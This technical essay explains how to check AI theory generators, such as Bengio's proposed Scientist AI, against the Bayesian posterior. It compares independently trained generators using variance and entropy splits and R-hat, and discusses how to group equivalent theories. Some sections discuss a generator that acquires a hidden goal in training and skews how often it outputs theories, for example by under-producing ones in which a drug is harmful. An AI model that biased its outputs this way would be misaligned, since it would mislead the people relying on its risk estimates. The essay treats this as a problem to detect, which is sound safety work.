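# Telling Warranted Diversity from Model Differences in AI Systems That Sample Scientific Theories

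## What a theory generator is and why its samples should differ

A theory generator is a machine-learning model that outputs one candidate theory at random each time it runs. The theory might be a set of equations for a chemical reaction or a diagram of which genes switch on which others. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed AI systems that answer questions by drawing on many theories, each weighted by how well the evidence supports it, instead of using only the best one. When several theories fit the evidence, a good generator outputs different ones on different runs.

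This randomness makes generators hard to check. Suppose that two teams each train a generator on the same data, run it once, and get incompatible theories. The data may not settle the matter. One training run may have missed a theory it should have found. Or one generator may have acquired a goal in training that nobody gave it, and that goal may bias its output. The same two theories could appear in all three cases. Telling these cases apart requires comparing how probable each kind of theory is under each generator, and it helps a great deal to know what those probabilities should be.

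### The posterior over theories

Bayes' rule gives the answer. The posterior of a theory T, meaning its probability once the data D are in, is

P(T | D) ∝ P(T) × P(D | T).

The first factor is the prior, the theory's probability before anyone looks at the data. The second is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data if the theory is true. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each theory's product by the sum of the products for all the theories gives probabilities that add up to one.

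*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) bases a theory's prior on its length in bits when written in some fixed language. Each bit halves the prior, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. This is a numerical form of Occam's razor. Longer theories can still compete, but each additional bit must at least double the likelihood to offset the lower prior.

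For example, three theories, A, B and C, might explain the same data. B takes one more bit to state than A and makes the data 1.2 times as probable as A does. C takes three more bits to state than A and makes the data 3.2 times as probable as A does.

| Theory | Extra bits | Prior, relative to A | Likelihood, relative to A | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
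| B | 1 | 1/2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 3 | 1/8 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A is the best theory here, but it has an even chance of being wrong. An experimental result eight times as probable under A as under either rival would raise A's posterior to about 0.89. But such data are often expensive. Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, note that a few thousand data points count as high-throughput in research on battery materials, and that measurements of how strongly the same molecule binds to a protein can differ by orders of magnitude between techniques. They distinguish noise in the measurements from the uncertainty that remains because several theories are compatible with a finite dataset. The posterior expresses the second kind of uncertainty, which further experiments can reduce.

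The surviving theories need not resemble one another. Suppose that two genes, X and Y, are active in the same cells. "X switches on Y" and "Y switches on X" may explain the pattern equally well. A theory with no link between them explains it badly, and many causal models forbid a theory with both links because it contains a loop. In those models, a search that adds or removes one link at a time must pass through a bad theory to get from one good theory to the other. Bengio and his co-authors picture the space of theories as a landscape in which altitude is probability. Each mountain is a mode of the posterior, which is a group of similar theories with high probability, separated from other such groups by improbable ones. The generator should return both gene theories until someone runs an experiment that would make one of them improbable, such as disabling X and watching Y.

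### Two designs for a Scientist AI

The 2025 paper builds an AI system around this posterior. Bengio and colleagues call it Scientist AI and offer it as an alternative to AI agents, systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. It has two parts. A *world model* generates theories, in the form of statements linked by cause and effect, and should generate each with its posterior probability. This is a theory generator in the exact sense. An *inference machine* then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

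P(answer | question, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(answer | question, T),

where the sum runs over all theories T. No computer can carry out that sum over every possible theory, so the plan is to train a neural network to approximate the result.

Samples should differ because the system averages their predictions. Suppose the chance that a new drug causes serious harm is 1 per cent under theories A and B, but 90 per cent under C. With the weights from the table, the average is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.9, or about 19 per cent. A system that kept only the best theory would report 1 per cent. Bengio and his co-authors want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks another AI's dangerous actions, and a guardrail could allow an action at a 1 per cent risk of harm that it would block at 19 per cent. They argue that ordinary training does not prevent a network from dropping theories, because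 a network that puts all its probability on one of several equally good explanations scores as well as one that keeps them all.

The method they have in mind for training such a generator is the GFlowNet (generative flow network), which builds an object step by step and outputs each finished object with probability proportional to a given score, the reward. To build a causal graph, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, it starts with no arrows. At each step the network assigns probabilities to the possible additions and to stopping, and a random draw decides. Adding arrows in different orders can produce the same graph, so training must make the total probability of all routes to a graph G proportional to its reward R(G), as *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) sets out. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022) takes the reward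 to be prior times likelihood, R(G) = P(G) × P(D | G), so a generator that meets this condition samples from the posterior without anyone having to compute the total reward over all graphs. Jain and colleagues point out that older methods, which make small random changes to the previous sample, can take exponentially long to cross from one peak to another, whereas a GFlowNet starts afresh each time. As of 2025, researchers had tried these methods only on theories from single domains, short enough for a network much smaller than a frontier AI to write down.

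A newer version of the proposal comes from LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit. Its central component, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), is a *Predictor* that takes a statement, with some context, and estimates the statement's posterior probability. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.05 to "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030". An *Explainer* proposes further statements that bear on the question, as a mathematician might sketch a proof before judging whether a conjecture is true. The Predictor assigns probabilities to those statements too, and the system can average over several sets of them to improve its first estimate.

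In the 2025 design, the sampled theories should follow the posterior, so how often a theory turns up is evidence about the generator. The 2026 design does not require this of its Explainer. Its designers describe the Explainer as a device for saving computation and leave all judgements of truth to the Predictor. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical account of the same project by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, goes further and says that the generating part may even produce misleading or self-serving arguments, provided that the part that estimates probabilities evaluates them neutrally. Two Explainers with quite different habits could therefore be paired with Predictors that agree on everything. Comparisons of 2026 systems should use the Predictor's probabilities, which one can request directly, whereas for a 2025 generator one has to estimate the probabilities from samples.

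### One target for every training run

Most machine learning has no standard for how much two training runs should agree. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained many networks of the same design on simulated springs, pendulums and orbits, each from a different random starting point. Each network learned an energy-like function for every physical system and a shared rule for turning those functions into predicted accelerations. The rule was a weighted mix of 172 candidate terms. Training minimised prediction error. The weights varied greatly between runs, but the networks' internal activations, once reduced to their main component, were strongly correlated.

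On the simplest systems, more than 90 per cent of the runs produced something close to the Hamiltonian description of mechanics, which adds kinetic and potential energy. On harder systems, the runs moved towards the Lagrangian description, which in its simplest form subtracts potential energy from kinetic energy. The 90 per cent figure reflects what this training procedure tends to find. Training to minimise error does not tie that figure to the odds of the two descriptions given the data, so there is no basis for calling it too high or too low.

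Training towards a posterior supplies the missing standard. The 2026 paper requires a training objective J, a measure of how far a Predictor Q is from its target, with

J(Q) = 0 if Q is the posterior, and J(Q) > 0 for every other Q.

The 2025 paper makes the corresponding point about GFlowNets, that a network whose training loss is exactly zero samples with exactly the desired probabilities. These are proportional to prior times likelihood, and only one distribution fits that description. Questions with contradictory premises are an exception, since their answers have no defined probability. Two generators that have both reached the minimum with the same data and the same prior therefore have the same distribution, even if their internal weights have nothing in common. Having the same prior includes using the same language for writing theories down, since the language determines how many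 bits each theory takes.

The idea of checking generators against each other is an inference from this uniqueness; Bengio and colleagues state their guarantee for a single Predictor. No real training run reaches the minimum, but the check also works if the generators are only close to the posterior. If two generators each give a hypothesis, such as "X switches on Y", a probability within 0.05 of the posterior's, their probabilities differ by at most 0.10. A larger gap means that at least one of them is off by more than 0.05. Agreement doesn't show that both are accurate, because they can share an error.

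Training is expensive, and a second generator that repeats the first adds nothing to the answers. The reason to train several is the worry about hidden objectives, which are goals that a network pursues through its outputs and that its designers did not specify. The network begins with random weights, and according to Fornasiere and colleagues it is then very unlikely to have coherent goals, since pursuing a goal takes many coordinated choices. The posterior, which is the target of training, has no goals either. Their concern is that the network might happen to acquire a goal during optimisation. The 2026 paper treats optimisation as a random process that depends on the starting weights, the order of the data and noise in the updates. Its safety theorem bounds the chance that a training run ends in a dangerous Predictor.

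An accident of this kind may not happen the same way in every training run. If one run ends with a generator that produces too few theories in which a certain drug is harmful, a second run from different random weights may well lack this bias, and the two will then give different probabilities to "the drug is harmful". This disagreement would not appear if every run picked up the same goal, say from a flaw in the shared data. The first generator's bias also can't be detected from any single output, because it lies in how often the generator produces each theory, and every theory can still fit the data well, have a reasonable length, and be allowed by the posterior.

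### What one pair of samples is worth

Return to theories A, B and C, with posterior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and take two generators that match this posterior perfectly. Run each once. Both output A with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, both output B with probability 0.09, and both output C with probability 0.04. The probability that they disagree is

1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62.

So two flawless generators contradict each other in 62 per cent of such trials. This figure comes entirely from the posterior. It would fall to about 20 per cent after the experiment that raises the probability of A to 0.89. With a hundred equally probable theories, it would be 99 per cent.

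Suppose the second generator is instead badly biased and swaps the probabilities of A and C, giving them 0.2 and 0.5. The pair then agrees with probability 0.10 + 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.29 and disagrees with probability 0.71. A single disagreement therefore multiplies the odds of this bias by 0.71/0.62, or about 1.15, which would raise its probability from 9 per cent to about 10 per cent.

Some faults even make disagreement rarer. A generator that always outputs A, and never B or C, disagrees with a perfect generator in only half of all trials, which is less often than two perfect generators disagree with each other. Two generators with this fault never disagree, so judging training by how often samples match would rank them above two perfect generators.

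Over many runs, however, the unbiased generator outputs C about one time in five, and the biased one about one time in two.

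## Splitting the variation into a part within generators and a part between them

Let G1 be the unbiased generator and G2 the biased one. Their probabilities for theories A, B and C are

G1 = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and G2 = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

One sample from each will differ 71 per cent of the time. But two samples from G1 differ 62 per cent of the time, and so do two samples from G2, which has the same three probabilities in another order. Most of the 71 per cent is therefore variation that each generator shows on its own. Subtracting it leaves

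2(0.71) − 0.62 − 0.62 = 0.18.

This equals the squared distance between the two distributions, (0.5 − 0.2)² + (0.3 − 0.3)² + (0.2 − 0.5)². The same holds for any two generators. If they give theory i the probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, one sample from each will match with probability Σpᵢqᵢ, while two samples from the same generator will match with probability Σpᵢ² or Σqᵢ². So

2(1 − Σpᵢqᵢ) − (1 − Σpᵢ²) − (1 − Σqᵢ²) = Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)².

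The result is zero only if the generators give every theory the same probability, however often their samples differ.

The subtraction also corrects the ranking that favoured a generator which always produces A. Its samples differ from G1's only half the time, but they never differ from each other, so its distance from G1 is 2(0.5) − 0.62 − 0 = 0.38. This is larger than the distance between G1 and G2.

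### The variance of a single hypothesis

The law of total variance makes the same separation one hypothesis at a time. Take the hypothesis "the theory is A" and score each sample 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. Now choose one of M generators at random and draw a sample from it. The variance of the score is the average variance within the generators plus the variance of the generators' own averages. A score that equals 1 with probability p has average p and variance p(1 − p), so the law becomes

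p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/M) Σ pₘ(1 − pₘ) + (1/M) Σ (pₘ − p̄)²,

where pₘ is the probability that generator m gives the hypothesis and p̄ is the mean of these probabilities.

For theory A, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 within G1 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 within G2, which average 0.205. The two probabilities each differ from their mean of 0.35 by 0.15, so the variance between the generators is 0.15² = 0.0225. The two parts add up to the total variance, 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, and about a tenth of it lies between the generators. For theory B, the variance between the generators is zero because both give B the same probability.

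### The entropy of all theories at once

Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is as a whole. It is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. A generator that always outputs the same theory has an entropy of zero, and one that chooses evenly among eight theories has an entropy of three bits. Pooling equal numbers of samples from two generators gives

entropy of the pool = average entropy of the generators + Jensen–Shannon divergence.

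The last term is the between part, which is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are identical. For G1 and G2, the pool is (0.35, 0.3, 0.35).

| Pair of generators | Pooled entropy (bits) | Within part (bits) | Between part (bits) | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 and a copy of G1 | 1.485 | 1.485 | 0 | 0 |
| G1 and G2 | 1.581 | 1.485 | 0.096 | 0.18 |
| G1 and "always A" | 1.054 | 0.743 | 0.311 | 0.38 |
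| "Always A" and a copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) explains that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the information a sample carries about which distribution it came from. Suppose a fair coin decides whether G1 or G2 runs, and an observer sees only the theory that comes out. Before seeing it, the observer has one bit of uncertainty about the source. Theory A makes G1 the likelier source by 5 to 2, which leaves 0.863 bits of uncertainty. Theory C favours G2 by the same odds, so it leaves the same amount. Theory B is equally probable under both and leaves the full bit. Since A or C comes up 70 per cent of the time, the average uncertainty left is 0.7 × 0.863 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.904 bits, so the sample gives the observer an average of 0.096 bits of information about the source.

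That is only 6 per cent of the pooled entropy, even though the generators' probabilities for A differ by 30 percentage points. A small share therefore doesn't mean that the generators are nearly interchangeable. In the earlier drug example, the risk of serious harm is 19 per cent under G1 and about 46 per cent under G2.

The between part's percentage can shrink further without the generators becoming any more alike. Suppose each theory also contains ten yes/no details that the data don't bear on, and both generators settle each detail by a fair coin flip. This adds ten bits to the within part and nothing to the between part, whose share drops from 6 per cent to 0.8 per cent. The between part in bits is a better figure to report than its share. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can't exceed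 the logarithm of the number of models or of the number of possible outcomes, whichever is smaller. For two generators the maximum is one bit, which they reach when they have no theory in common.

Even when measured in bits, the variation between generators gives little weight to rare hypotheses. If one generator assigns "the drug is lethal" a probability of 1 per cent and another assigns it 3 per cent, the divergence on that question is 0.004 bits, although the second probability is three times the first.

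*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) derives variance and entropy from different penalties for wrong predictions. Variance follows from squared error, and entropy from a logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit as the probability given to the true answer approaches zero. Entropy is therefore the more natural choice when the worst mistake would be to drop a true theory altogether.

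### The Gelman–Rubin statistic

Statisticians have long made this comparison to check Markov chain Monte Carlo, the older sampling method that moves through the posterior in small random steps. A chain of samples can look stable while it is stuck in one part of the posterior, so the usual practice is to start several chains in different places and see whether they agree. The statistic that Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin introduced in 1992, written R̂ and pronounced "R-hat", does this for any number that one can compute from a sample. In the form that Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *Nested R̂*, use,

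R̂ = √(1 + B/W),

where W is the average variance within the chains and B is the variance of the chains' averages. Chains that agree give a value near 1.

We can compute R̂ for generators by treating each one as a chain. For "the theory is A", W is 0.205 and B is 0.045. B is twice the 0.0225 found above because the formula divides by the number of chains minus one, the standard correction for treating a few chains as a sample of all the chains one might have run. With many samples, R̂ is √(1 + 0.045/0.205), or about 1.10.

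Gelman and Rubin's limit for R̂ was 1.1, which would have made G1 and G2 a borderline case. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend 1.01 because they found that R̂ can fall below 1.1 well before the chains have converged. If two generators' probabilities for a hypothesis average 0.35, the old limit allows a gap of about 29 percentage points and the new one a gap of about 10. Even the new limit can miss differences on rare hypotheses, since probabilities of 1 and 3 per cent give an R̂ of only 1.005.

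Vehtari and his co-authors also fixed two faults in R̂. The old R̂ compares averages, so it can miss a chain that has the right average but too little spread. In their simulations, one chain in four had a third of the variance of the others, and the old R̂ stayed well under 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions. It also fails when a few extreme values dominate the variance. Their version replaces each value with its rank among all the draws and converts the ranks to scores on a bell curve, which limits the influence of extreme values. It then repeats the calculation on each draw's distance from the median, a step they call folding, to detect differences in spread.

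For generators, these repairs matter when the quantity is numerical, such as a reaction rate or the number of arrows in a causal graph. A generator that produces the right average number of arrows but never very sparse or very dense graphs could pass the old test and fail the folded one. For a yes/no hypothesis, ranking only relabels the two values, so R̂ stays the same. In *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022) in effect turn numerical quantities into yes/no hypotheses by computing R̂ for statements of the form "the value is at most x" and looking for the x at which the chains differ most.

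All these versions examine one quantity at a time, so they can miss differences in how generators combine hypotheses. Suppose two generators each give "X switches on Y" and "Z switches on W" a probability of one half, but one always includes both links or neither, and the other always includes exactly one. R̂ is 1 for each link, although the generators have no theory in common. Lambert and Vehtari (2020), in *R∗*, deal with such cases by training a classifier to guess which chain produced each draw. They train it on 70 per cent of the draws, test it on the rest, and divide its accuracy by that of random guessing. In the two-link example, a good classifier is always right, so R∗ is 1/0.5 = 2. For G1 and G2, the best strategy is to guess G1 on seeing A, G2 on seeing C, and either on seeing B. This is right 65 per cent of the time, so R∗ is 0.65/0.5 = 1.3.

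The nested R̂ of Margossian and his co-authors matches the structure of the generator problem most closely. It was designed for running thousands of short chains, where each chain's average is noisy even after the chain has converged. By the law of total variance, the variance of that average is the sum of a part that depends on the starting point and a part due to sampling noise. The method therefore starts a group of independent chains from each point and compares the group averages. Larger groups reduce the noise but not the effect of the starting point. Here, a training run corresponds to the starting point, and repeated samples from the finished generator correspond to the group of chains. With n samples from each of two identical generators, the ordinary R̂ is roughly √(1 + 1/n), which stays above 1.01 until n reaches about 50.

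Running a chain for longer can make it converge, but drawing more samples from a trained generator only gives a more precise estimate of its error.

### Why the between part means something else in deep ensembles

Machine-learning researchers use the same arithmetic but often interpret it the opposite way. A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design and training data but different random seeds. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced it as a way to estimate uncertainty. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) describes a Bayesian interpretation in which each network resembles one sample from the posterior. Differences between networks then indicate *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and the spread within each network indicates *aleatoric* uncertainty,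 which comes from chance in the outcomes. *JUCAL* (2026) contrasts two extremes. The uncertainty is aleatoric if every network gives all the possible answers equal probability, and epistemic if each network is certain of one answer but the answers differ between networks.

Generators require a very different reading, as theories A, B and C show. In an ideal ensemble of ten networks, five would be certain of A, three of B and two of C. Ten ideal generators would each output A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The pooled distribution is the same in both cases, with an entropy of 1.485 bits, but all of that entropy is between networks in the ensemble and within each generator in the other case. Each generator's target is the whole posterior, so its own outputs should reflect the uncertainty about the world, and any between part is an error in at least one generator.

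This changes the significance of a result that is damaging for ensembles. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) describes a case in which a hidden bit determines the outcome under one condition, but all the training data come from another condition, where outcomes are fair coin flips. No amount of such data reveals the bit. Networks trained to the best possible prediction all answer "50 per cent", so their disagreement is zero even though there is a full bit of epistemic uncertainty. In Young's experiments, the ensemble's estimate of that uncertainty fell by three orders of magnitude while the true value stayed flat. Theory generators, however, ought to behave this way. As training improves, the between-generator part should fall to zero, and the uncertainty should remain in the within-generator part.

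Several other criticisms also matter less when the split is used to compare generators. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object that the between part measures conflict and not ignorance. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally credible for a yes/no question, which is a common way to represent knowing nothing, the between part is only 0.28 bits. It reaches its maximum of one bit when half the credence is on "certainly yes" and half on "certainly no". This makes it a poor measure of ignorance, but a comparison of generators is meant to detect conflict. Bickford Smith and his co-authors show that the between part can be a bad estimate of how much uncertainty further data would remove, but comparing two finished generators doesn't require that estimate. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification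 for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the class of models. The split depends less on convention when comparing generators, because we know which generator produced each sample.

Other objections do carry over. Wimmer and her co-authors point out that the entropy-based measure changes when probabilities shift together, even if their spread stays the same. If two generators give a hypothesis 45 and 55 per cent, the part between them is 0.007 bits, but if they give it 0 and 10 per cent, it is 0.052 bits. The difference is defensible, since a generator that never produces a true hypothesis is worse than one that produces it slightly too seldom. But it means that the same number of bits can correspond to different gaps in probability. The variance version, which *An Isotropic Approach to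 Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts partly to avoid this problem, gives 0.0025 for both pairs. R̂ divides by the variance within generators, so it again depends on where the probabilities lie.

Christensen and colleagues found that when two generators each put all their probability on one answer to a yes/no question, the between part is either zero or one bit. More generally, once the average entropy of two models falls below half a bit, the within part limits the values that the between part can take. G1 and G2 are well above that threshold, but hypotheses to which both generators assign probabilities near zero or one fall below it.

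A more serious problem is that the within part measures the variation the generators show, which may differ from the variation the posterior warrants. The pair of G1 and "always A" has a within part of 0.743 bits, half the correct figure, and two copies of "always A" have a within part of zero. A small between part also doesn't rule out a shared error. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that ensemble members with highly correlated solutions give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their common prediction is inaccurate. In the experiments of Wimmer and her co-authors, the between part of a deep ensemble stayed very low even when they shrank images of handwritten digits to about three pixels by three and accuracy fell sharply.

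### The between part in small samples

The figures so far use exact probabilities. Estimating the probabilities from samples makes the between part too large. If we draw 100 samples from each of two copies of G1, one copy might output A 53 times and the other 47 times. The estimated divergence can't be negative, so these chance differences never cancel out, and the copies appear to differ.

With K possible theories and n samples, the entropy of the observed frequencies is on average about (K − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits below the true entropy. For three theories, the shortfall is about 0.014 bits for each generator's 100 samples and 0.007 bits for the pool of 200. The between part is the pooled entropy minus the within part, so when its true value is zero, the estimate averages about 0.007 bits. This is small compared with the 0.096 bits that separate G1 from G2, but larger than the 0.004 bits that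 separate risks of 1 and 3 per cent.

One remedy is to estimate the error and subtract it. *Deep generative selection models of T and B cell receptor repertoires* (2020) estimates the false information in a finite dataset by shuffling the data to destroy any real correlation. For generators, one could pool the samples, split them at random into two groups many times, and subtract the average divergence between the groups from the divergence measured between the generators. The squared distance needs no such correction if one estimates each of the three disagreement rates from pairs of distinct samples, because each estimate is then right on average.

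Having few generators biases the result in the other direction. Christensen and colleagues show that even with exact probabilities, a handful of models understates the between part across all possible training runs. For variance, dividing by the number of models minus one removes this bias. Entropy has no exact equivalent, so they use an approximate correction, the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each model left out in turn. With two generators, it doubles the between part from 0.096 to 0.19 bits. The correction is appropriate for estimating how much training runs vary in general, but not for measuring how far apart these two generators are.

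The bias is worst when there are many possible theories. *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (2015) finds that when a distribution has a long tail of rare items, the bias shrinks more slowly than 1/N, where N is the number of samples. In the extreme case, every sampled theory is unique. The pool of 200 then has an entropy of log₂ 200, and each generator's 100 samples have an entropy of log₂ 100. The difference is exactly one bit, the value for generators with nothing in common, even if the two generators are identical. Shuffling also gives one bit, so the corrected estimate is zero whether the generators are identical or very different. Counts of exact matches can't distinguish these cases unless some of the sampled theories count as the same.

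## Deciding when two sampled theories are the same hypothesis

All the figures so far depend on which outputs count as the same theory. Suppose one copy of G1 always writes theory A as "X switches on Y" and another always writes it as "X activates Y". A program that compares text would count these as two theories, each with probability 0.5 under one copy and zero under the other. The measured divergence between the copies would be 0.5 bits, about five times the 0.096 bits between G1 and the biased G2. A program could also make the opposite mistake and treat A and C as one theory. It would then give that theory a probability of 0.7 under both G1 and G2, hiding the bias.

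A grouping sorts the outputs into classes, and the probability of a class is the total probability of its members. Merging two classes can never raise the Jensen–Shannon divergence, because a theory's class can't carry more information about its source than the theory itself. Merging can, however, raise the squared distance. If one generator gives each of two wordings 0.1 more probability than another does, merging the wordings raises their contribution from 0.02 to 0.04. The divergence is therefore the better measure for comparing groupings.

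### Renamed variables and relabelled graphs

Differences in notation are the easiest to remove. The equations v = aS/(b + S) and v = kS/(m + S) express the same rate law if a, b, k and m are unknown constants. A program can detect this by converting every theory to a canonical form, a standard version that all equivalent theories share. For an equation, it might sort the terms and number the unknown constants in order of appearance. The names of measured quantities must stay unchanged, since swapping X and Y in "gene X switches on gene Y" produces a different theory.

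Causal graphs over named genes are just as easy to compare. An alphabetical list of the arrows is the same no matter what order a generator added them in. Molecules are harder because their atoms are numbered arbitrarily. Two molecular graphs are the same, or isomorphic, if some renumbering turns one into the other.

Arbitrary numbering can also distort the probabilities of a GFlowNet. When a molecule has two interchangeable atoms, attaching a new atom to either one gives the same result, so training should add up the probabilities of the two steps. *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* (Ma, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the usual training methods did not do this. *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2025) then showed that, as a result, a perfectly trained generator that builds graphs node by node outputs a graph G with probability proportional to R(G)/|Aut(G)| instead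 of the reward R(G), where |Aut(G)| is the number of renumberings that leave G unchanged. Multiplying the reward by |Aut(G)| removes the bias.

In one of their experiments, a generator started with six unconnected nodes and added links until it had a connected graph. Every connected graph had a reward of 1. There are 112 such graphs if the numbering of nodes is ignored, and 26,704 if it is not. The network estimated the total reward at 112 with the correction and 26,706 without it. A chain of six nodes has 360 distinct numberings, while the graph with every possible link has only one. An uncorrected generator should therefore output the chain 360 times as often as the fully linked graph, although their rewards are equal.

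When a generator assembles molecules from ready-made fragments, the bias favours symmetrical fragments. In 5,000 molecules, Kim and colleagues counted 5,220 cyclohexane rings without the correction and 1,042 with it.

A corrected and an uncorrected generator can thus differ greatly for reasons unrelated to the evidence, and two uncorrected generators can agree on the wrong distribution. Converting outputs to canonical forms doesn't fix this, because it only merges outputs that the generator has already produced at the wrong rates. Causal graphs over named variables don't have this problem, since no renumbering may exchange two names, unless the graphs also contain several unnamed hidden causes.

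### Theories that fit the same observations

Some theories are plainly different and yet predict the same observations. The graph X→Y→Z means that X affects Y and Y affects Z. It implies that X and Z are independent once Y is known. The graphs X←Y←Z and X←Y→Z imply the same independence and no others. Bayes' rule shows why:

P(X) P(Y | X) P(Z | Y) = P(Z) P(Y | Z) P(X | Y) = P(Y) P(X | Y) P(Z | Y).

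These are the three graphs' formulas for the joint probability of X, Y and Z. Each graph can produce any pattern of observations that the other two can. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent. X→Y←Z is not equivalent to them, because it makes X and Z independent until Y is known and generally dependent afterwards.

*Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, 2024) describes a test for equivalence that Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved correct in 1990. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same v-structures, in which two unlinked variables both have arrows into a third. The canonical form of an equivalence class keeps an arrowhead only where all the members share it. For the three graphs above, the canonical form is X—Y—Z.

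Suppose one generator outputs only X→Y→Z and another outputs only X←Y←Z. Their outputs never match as graphs but always belong to the same class, so the divergence between the generators is one bit over graphs and zero over classes.

The disagreement doesn't affect passive prediction. Let Y be the level of a protein in the blood and Z the amount of liver damage. A doctor who measures Y can predict Z equally well with either graph. But the graphs differ on the effect of a drug that raises Y. Under X→Y→Z, the drug changes the amount of liver damage. Under X←Y←Z, it doesn't, because the damage affects the protein level and not the reverse. Deleu gives the example of a barometer, whose reading predicts the weather even though moving its needle doesn't change the weather.

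A faithful generator would output all three graphs. Observations can't distinguish between them, so if the graphs have equal priors and the priors on their link strengths also match, their posterior probabilities are equal. Once the data have ruled out every graph outside the class, each has a probability of one third. Two of the three predict that raising Y changes Z, so the correct probability of that effect is two thirds. The two generators in the example give it probabilities of one and zero, and comparing the graphs only by class would detect neither error.

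Comparing theories only by class could also miss a hidden bias. If a generator always chose the member of the class in which a drug is harmless, the comparison would not detect it.

Which graphs are equivalent also depends on the data. An experiment that changes X separates X→Y→Z, in which Y and Z respond, from the other two graphs, in which they don't. An experiment that changes Y separates all three. Stronger assumptions can also separate graphs without any experiment. Deleu's example is linear models with normally distributed noise of the same variance in every variable, where passive observations can in principle identify a single graph. In these cases, grouping by links and v-structures would merge graphs that the evidence can distinguish.

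### Theories at different levels

Theories can also differ without being rivals. One generator might use the quantum mechanics of electrons to explain how a drug binds to a protein, while another might use a chemist's rule about which groups of atoms attract each other. Both explanations may be useful and correct.

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI to produce theories at several levels because its computing power is limited. The equations of quantum physics are short, but using them to predict how a large molecule behaves takes an enormous amount of computation. A network that can't complete the computation will tend to underestimate how well the equations fit the data, which lowers their estimated posterior. Chemical theories, whose predictions are less general but require less computation, then receive more weight. For still larger systems, the same reasoning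 favours biological concepts over chemical ones.

Two generators with different computing budgets could therefore produce different mixtures of physical and chemical theories while matching on every measurable outcome. It is better to group the theories by what they predict in the same test, such as whether the drug still binds after a chemist removes a particular group of atoms, than to merge a physical theory with a chemical one or treat them as competitors. Each has implications that the other lacks, and both can be true at once.

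This also helps when two samples concern different subjects. In the 2025 design, each sample covers only part of a causal model, so one might describe a drug's effect on the liver and the next its effect on the heart. Comparing the probabilities of individual arrows and causal paths applies the same idea to graphs.

### Grouping theories written in ordinary language

Free text has no simple canonical form. This matters for Scientist AI because the 2026 version by Bengio and colleagues expresses its hypotheses as true-or-false statements in natural language. Giving two Predictors the same sentence avoids most of the problem, but statements that a generator writes itself still have to be matched.

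The best-known method comes from research on errors in language models. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, wanted to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. Their procedure samples several answers to a question, usually ten, and sorts them into classes by meaning. It compares each answer with the first member of each existing class. The answer joins a class if the two texts entail each other, so that if either is true, the other must be too. If it matches no class, it starts a new one. A second language model judges the entailments. The semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution over the resulting classes.

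Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 79 per cent of the time. The figure was 69 per cent for entropy computed from the exact wording, and would be 50 per cent for guessing.

When GPT-4 rewrote a sentence from a longer text, such as a biography, one version might be about the person's family and the next about their profession. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and compared the answers.

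Only the grouping step applies to theory generators, because high entropy is not a fault when several theories fit the data. The samples can be prepared as in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, a 2026 paper on language models, which pools all the models' answers and groups them once so that the same classes apply to every model. Shuffling the pool first is a sensible addition, because the procedure compares new texts with the first member of each class, and one generator's style could otherwise determine how the other's texts are grouped.

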